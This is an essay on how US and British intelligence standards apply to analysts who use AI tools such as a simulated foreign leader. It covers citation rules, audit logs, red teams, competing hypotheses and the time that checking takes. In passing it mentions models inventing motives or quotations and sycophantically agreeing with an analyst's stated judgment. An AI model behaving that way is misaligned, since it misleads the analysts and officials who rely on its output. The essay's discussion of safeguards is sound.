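Following the standards does not guarantee a correct judgment. ODNI, which issues ICD 203, requires every agency to evaluate its products against the standards, but the directive does not set out how to score forecasts against events. The paragraph about the bridges would be good tradecraft even if the army crossed in January. McMahon cites earlier work by Welton Chang that distinguishes following tradecraft standards from performing well.

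### Citing a model as a source

In December 2024 the ODNI issued Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) 206-01, on how to cite public and commercial information. According to Federal News Network, it replaced a 2017 version that was not public, and it applies both to purely open-source reports and to assessments that combine all kinds of sources. It was the first version to cover AI tools, as Pangea Research explains in a guide to the standard.

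A citation must let readers judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. *ICS 206–01*, a checklist by the blogger Zubic, lists the tool's name, the model version and settings, the origin of the training data, and performance figures.

Pangea Research compares an AI tool to a human source. The tool's training data corresponds to the source's access, its accuracy rate to the source's reliability, and its known failures to the source's limitations. By these standards, an analyst could say little in favour of a simulated president. The model has only what people wrote down, whereas a human source with good access may have heard the real president speak. The analyst also could not give an accuracy rate unless somebody had tested the simulation on that leader's decisions. Without such a test, the most useful thing to include in the citation might be that this accuracy is unknown.

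Two other requirements could help against planted stories. If a data provider is not the original source, the citation should name whoever created the data and describe any changes to it, which could expose some false corroboration. Analysts must also keep, for at least a year, a record of any rapidly changing source that shaped their conclusions. A year is long enough to check a forecast about next spring, but a claim about a leader's motives may stay in his profile much longer.

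ICS 206-01 covers public and commercial information, but an agency might build a simulated leader mainly from secret cables. ICD 203 and ICD 206, the general directive on sourcing, cover those cables but don't tell analysts how to document an AI tool. It is also a little unclear whether ICS 206-01 is binding. Federal News Network describes its citation rules as requirements, but in GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, Jason Barrett, then the agencies' senior official for open-source intelligence, said, "It's guidance."

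### What the AI directive leaves to analysts

The agencies' general rules for AI are in ICD 505, published as ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Much of the directive concerns management. Each agency must appoint a chief AI officer, audit its AI systems periodically and test them for unexpected changes in performance. It must also record its models in a central registry once one exists. Four provisions matter most to an analyst with a simulated leader:

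- Staff remain responsible for any analysis that they derive from AI.
- They must be able to review, challenge and reject an AI system's findings when appropriate.
- Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it.
- Agencies must keep AI outputs traceable to their inputs "to the maximum extent practicable".

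ICD 505's only line on analytic bias refers readers to ICD 203, which does not mention AI. ICD 203 requires analysts to be aware of "their own assumptions and reasoning". An analyst can at least try to examine those, but a model's assumptions about a president are spread across billions of numbers. An analyst who uses a model is therefore responsible for mirror-imaging that the model introduced and that she may be unable to see.

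Most of ICD 505 does not apply to an unmodified chatbot that anyone can use for free. Agencies can also waive the minimum practices for managing risk if they report each waiver to the intelligence community's chief AI officer, normally within three days.

Secrecy can also leave an analyst with fewer colleagues to challenge her. If an AI system could reveal secret data it was given, its answers normally take the highest classification of any of that data. A simulated president built partly on one closely held intercept might therefore produce answers that few colleagues are allowed to read.

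None of the three documents appears to have changed in 2026, although the public evidence is weak. FAS's list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows no 2026 revision, but it also omits a 2022 amendment to ICD 203 and an amendment to ICD 505 that followed President Donald Trump's executive orders of January 2025, so a more recent amendment could be missing too.

Some of ICD 505's requirements may also have lost their basis without any amendment to the directive, which takes its minimum risk practices from a memorandum and framework that the Biden administration issued in October 2024. In a new memorandum signed on 5 June 2026, Trump told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revoked some Biden-era restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Congress may add requirements. A May 2026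 bill from the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) has sections on AI standards for the agencies and on AI and accidental escalation, but its section on labelling AI output concerns military targeting, not assessments of leaders.

### Proposals to fill the gaps

McMahon turns the third and fourth tradecraft standards into requirements for the AI tool itself. The tool should link its claims to documents, mark exact quotations, list its assumptions, and revise them when a new report contradicts them. If it offers an alternative explanation, it should give the reasons that explanation is weaker. It should also report facts before characterising them. In McMahon's example, a suspect drives through stop lights and goes the wrong way down a one-way street, and the tool should report those actions, not only that he drove "evasively". For a president, the equivalent would be "he left the parade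 after ten minutes" instead of "he snubbed the army".

These requirements are specific enough to test, and McMahon recommends an experiment but reports no results. The requirement that a judgment be plausible is a poor test for a language model, since models produce plausible text even when they are wrong. A tool could also follow the required format and still label an invented motive as a judgment.

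McMahon would also add a paragraph to ICD 203 saying that analysts who use generative AI "must rely on their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning. This would make clear that analysts are accountable for their judgments, but it would not make them more independent. In the Wharton puzzle experiment, access to an often mistaken AI made people more confident, so an analyst may sincerely believe that a judgment she took from an AI is her own.

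A more practical suggestion is a "pre-mortem" with two committees. The first would imagine how analysts might use an AI tool in a crisis, and the second would work out how that use could lead to an intelligence failure.

In *ai and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a delegation, in which decision-makers hand over the collection and interpretation of information that they cannot do themselves. An analyst who asks a model to interpret a president's words is therefore passing on a job already delegated to her. This is easy to defend when the job is translating 200 speeches, because she or a colleague can check a sample, but much harder when it is judging the president's intention, which neither she nor the decision-makers may be able to check for months.

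The British proposals concentrate more on the people who read assessments. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), an Alan Turing Institute study, drew on seven months of interviews, focus groups and an exercise in which senior officials responded to a simulated scenario. The officials generally had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to determine their causes. This distinction is sensible for leadership analysis, where a model may find an important speech but misidentify the motive behind it. The officials also trusted AI more when other sources supported it, but this support is good evidence only if the model did not rely on the same sources.

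Hughes and colleagues recommend standard terms for AI-related uncertainty and guidance on when to tell readers that AI contributed. Every assessment should make sense to a non-technical reader, with details of the system's performance available on request. Officials could have a short briefing on AI's limits before making a high-stakes decision that relies on it. An accreditation programme would check that the systems met minimum requirements.

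The threshold for telling readers about AI use is particularly important. If every assessment that used machine translation carried an AI warning, ministers would soon stop reading the warnings. It would be more useful to say that a model found the attaché's report but played no part in the judgment. The research shows what officials say they need, but it doesn't establish whether any of these measures would improve their decisions.

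### Records, sources and first judgments

The simplest safeguard is a record of every prompt and of what the model contributed to the draft. A reviewer could then see that an analyst had asked, "Isn't this mostly for show?", and try a neutral question. The rewording would probably matter, since the business-advice experiment showed how much a prompt's framing can change how cautious a model is. But a reviewer can't tell from the record what the analyst would have thought without the model. If the model suggests that bridges are the key to the president's plans, and she then writes the whole assessment herself, the most important idea may be recorded as hers.

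Tracing each claim to its original report is a stronger check on invented events and quotations. It works when the analyst reads the report and not just the model's description of it, since a genuine cable may not support the claim. The check is probably weakest against errors of understanding, which people in the greenhouse gas experiment mostly missed, although they caught most misspelt figures. For example, an analyst can quickly confirm from a cable that a general complained about the bridges, but the cable may contain no evidence about whether the president cares.

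Analysts can reduce anchoring by writing down their own judgment before they see the model's. Suppose an analyst gives a 40 percent chance of a crossing, sees that the model gives 70, and settles on 60. If she records all three numbers and does this for many questions, her agency can learn something from the average Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
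| Her first judgment | 0.20 |
| The model alone | 0.15 |
| Her revised judgment | 0.17 |

In this invented case, the model improved her forecasts, but she would have done even better by adopting its numbers. Another analyst's scores might show the reverse. Without each analyst's first judgment, the agency could not tell whether the model had helped either of them.

The aircraft experiments used this order, and their participants followed wrong advice much less often than those in the puzzle experiment. The tasks and participants differed too much for the order to explain the whole gap, but the results are consistent with the order having helped.

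Recording a judgment before seeing the model's answer could easily become a formality. An analyst in a hurry may type 50 percent just to see the answer. If she includes her first judgment in the prompt, a sycophantic model may agree with it. The method also doesn't help when the model chooses which 80 of 400 reports she should read, because she can't have a view on reports she hasn't seen.

### Competing hypotheses, red teams and second models

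Structured analytic techniques are written procedures meant to expose assumptions and alternatives. In the best known, analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst lists possible explanations and marks how well each piece of evidence fits each one. The aim is to find evidence against an explanation, since evidence that fits all of them does not help the analyst choose.

| Report | He plans to attack before spring | He is bluffing | He is undecided |
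|---|---|---|---|
| Troops move to the river | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Generals complain about the bridges | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |
| Floating bridges arrive in secret | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits |
| He gives a conciliatory speech | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits |

The report about the troops is the most alarming, but it does not help show which explanation is right. The secret delivery is more useful, because a president who is bluffing would normally want his neighbour to see the equipment. The table also shows a weakness in using the technique to judge intentions. "He is undecided" has no evidence against it, but only because an undecided president might do almost anything, so an analyst who simply counted the poor fits would always choose it.

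This technique used to take a lot of time. A May 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that AI tools can now test alternative hypotheses at scale. A model could compare 200 reports with five explanations, making 1,000 judgments within an hour. The article describes no trial of this, and a larger table is not necessarily better. If the model's judgments rest on the assumption that presidents listen to their generals, it may mark every engineering report as evidence against an attack, and one unexamined assumption will look like dozens of separate findings. The analyst could guard against this by filling in a random sample of the boxes herself before looking at the model's answers.

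A red team argues the adversary's side or attacks the agency's own conclusion. A model is convenient for this role because it has no reason to avoid annoying the head of the office. But a model instructed to object will nearly always produce an objection. Suppose it objects to 95 percent of wrong judgments and 90 percent of right ones. If a judgment had a 60 percent chance of being right, an objection lowers that chance only to 59 percent. The analyst should therefore judge the objection by its content, and check specific claims such as "the army has ordered 40 floating bridges" rather than generalities such as "leaders sometimes take risks."

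Using several models should help when they make different mistakes. Suppose that two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions and each gets 20 wrong:

| Overlap between their errors | Questions on which they disagree | Wrong answers among those on which they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 32 | 4 of 68 |
| Mostly shared errors | 16 | 12 of 84 |

When the two models share most of their errors, an analyst who investigates all 16 disagreements can correct up to eight of the first model's mistakes. She would miss the other 12 because both models give the same wrong answer. Disagreements are therefore a good place to start checking, but the answers on which the models agree need checking too. An agency can estimate how many errors the models share by testing both on old questions with known answers, although the models may have learned some of those answers in training.

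### Training, audits and past predictions

Nearly everyone who writes about AI in intelligence wants more training. ICD 203 already requires annual training in the analytic standards, and ICD 505 requires agencies to ensure that staff have basic AI skills. McMahon wants a common AI literacy programme for all the agencies, and Ellison's *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* argues for training the analysts who combine different kinds of intelligence.

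The evidence suggests the kind of training matters. Sherman Kent understood mirror-imaging well and still misjudged Nikita Khrushchev, so a lecture on the dangers of AI may achieve little. In the greenhouse gas experiment, showing people three wrong suggestions at the start did not clearly change how they checked later ones. Payment and immediate feedback on every answer worked better in the puzzle experiment, though people still accepted most of the wrong answers. An agency could imitate the feedback by planting errors in a model's summaries of old files and immediately telling analysts which ones they had missed.

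Audit logs record which documents a model used, what it produced and what the analyst did with it. They are most useful after a failure, when investigators need to know whether the warning was missing from the files, left out of the model's summary or unread in the analyst's queue. They could also show whether an analyst approves every draft within two minutes. But someone has to review the logs, and analysts may avoid asking a model awkward questions if they think a manager will read the logs.

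An agency will not find most errors of omission in ordinary logs, because nobody reads the reports that the model rejected. It can estimate how common these errors are by having an analyst read a random sample of the rejected reports. If a model sets aside 320 reports every day, one of which is important, an analyst who reads 20 of them at random has about a 6 percent chance of finding it. That is poor protection on any given day, but over 30 days she has an 86 percent chance of finding at least one important report and learning that the model is wrongly rejecting some.

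Scoring past predictions is the only direct test of whether these safeguards make assessments more accurate. The eighth standard helps by requiring judgments to be clear about likelihood, timing and the nature of the outcome. Reviewers can score a prediction such as "The president is unlikely to order troops across the river before spring", but "tensions will remain high" is too vague to score.

The main difficulty in testing a safeguard is the number of predictions required. Suppose a safeguard reduces the error rate from 20 to 15 percent, a large improvement. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual standard of statistical significance, an agency would need about 900 questions answered with the safeguard and 900 without it. Few teams make that many forecasts about leaders before their model is replaced. Teams could combine results from many countries, but a safeguard that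 works for routine questions about summits might still fail on a question about war.

### The time that checking takes

These checks can use up the time that AI saves. Suppose an analyst takes four hours to write a profile with 50 factual claims, and a model drafts it in five minutes. If she needs three minutes to trace each claim to its source, the job takes 2 hours 35 minutes and she saves almost an hour and a half. If she needs six minutes per claim, it takes just over five hours, which is longer than writing the profile herself. Using the model saves time only if she can check each claim in less than 4.7 minutes on average.

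An analyst can save time by checking selectively. In the paragraph about the river, the attaché's report and the assumption about the president deserve more attention than the spelling of the general's name. Analysts already have to identify linchpin assumptions under ICD 203, so they can start with those. The danger is that they will ask the model to choose which claims to check, and it will miss its own mistakes.

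Software could also do some of the recording. In an article proposing a searchable record in place of finished reports, The Cipher Brief argues that AI tools let analysts carry out and document each step of their work quickly. A computer can save prompts, model versions and document links automatically. But a model-generated record of careful reasoning does not show that anyone read the sources or thought carefully about alternatives.

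Hughes and colleagues cite a 2019 Deloitte estimate that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year on tasks such as transcription and research. The estimate is only a rough guide, because it comes from a consultancy and predates current language models. At eight hours a day, 45 days would give an analyst who writes 60 assessments a year six more hours to check each one, without working longer overall. Managers would have to accept better-checked assessments instead of more of them.

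Managers may well want speed instead. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said in June, "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive" (quoted in DiMolfetta 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). A warning of an attack is useless if it arrives after the attack has begun, however well sourced it is. ICD 203 requires analysis to be timely, and Hughes and colleagues warn that refusing to use AI could breach the British requirement for comprehensive coverage. A sensible agency would let a model's summary of a speech go out within the hour, clearly marked as unchecked, but insist on full checks before anyone used it to judge whether the president will attack.

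### Should the standards themselves change?

Some critics think agencies are trying to fit AI into rules that were already out of date. The May 2026 article in The Cipher Brief argues that the standards were designed for a world of scarce, secret information and long written reports, and that following them can become a bureaucratic performance. Officials can now buy satellite images and AI analysis from private companies, and may turn to them if agencies respond too slowly. The article also criticizes the standards for listing relevance to decision-makers only fifth of nine, on the sixth page of an eight-page document.

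The order of the list is a weak argument, because all nine standards apply. The article's better argument is that very polished visuals can convey more certainty than the underlying intelligence supports, while the rules give little guidance on how to prevent this. A simulated leader has the same problem. It may speak fluently for an hour based on three old interviews, with no sign in its manner of how little evidence it has. An agency could require the program to show its sources and the age of the latest one beside every answer.

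The article proposes keeping the standards but expanding them to cover the data that goes into an AI system, the prompts and the reasons for choosing a model. It also proposes building the standards into analysts' software. McMahon proposes something similar but would begin by adding a single paragraph to ICD 203.

A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief found that very few assessments used ICD 203's probability framework, which the writer calls "restrictive and cumbersome". If analysts already ignore a scale with seven probability ranges, they may not fill in a form about model versions and training data either. The former analyst wants simpler probability ranges, which more people might use. Giving up some precision for wider use would be reasonable for likelihoods, but simplifying the rules on sources would remove the details a reader needs to find a fabrication.

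The same writer says that the best intelligence work is often an email or a phone call to the official concerned. An analyst who has spent the morning talking to a simulated president may tell a minister over the phone that the president "seems worried about the bridges". The minister will hear no citation or confidence level, and may not think to ask whether she means the real president or the simulated one.
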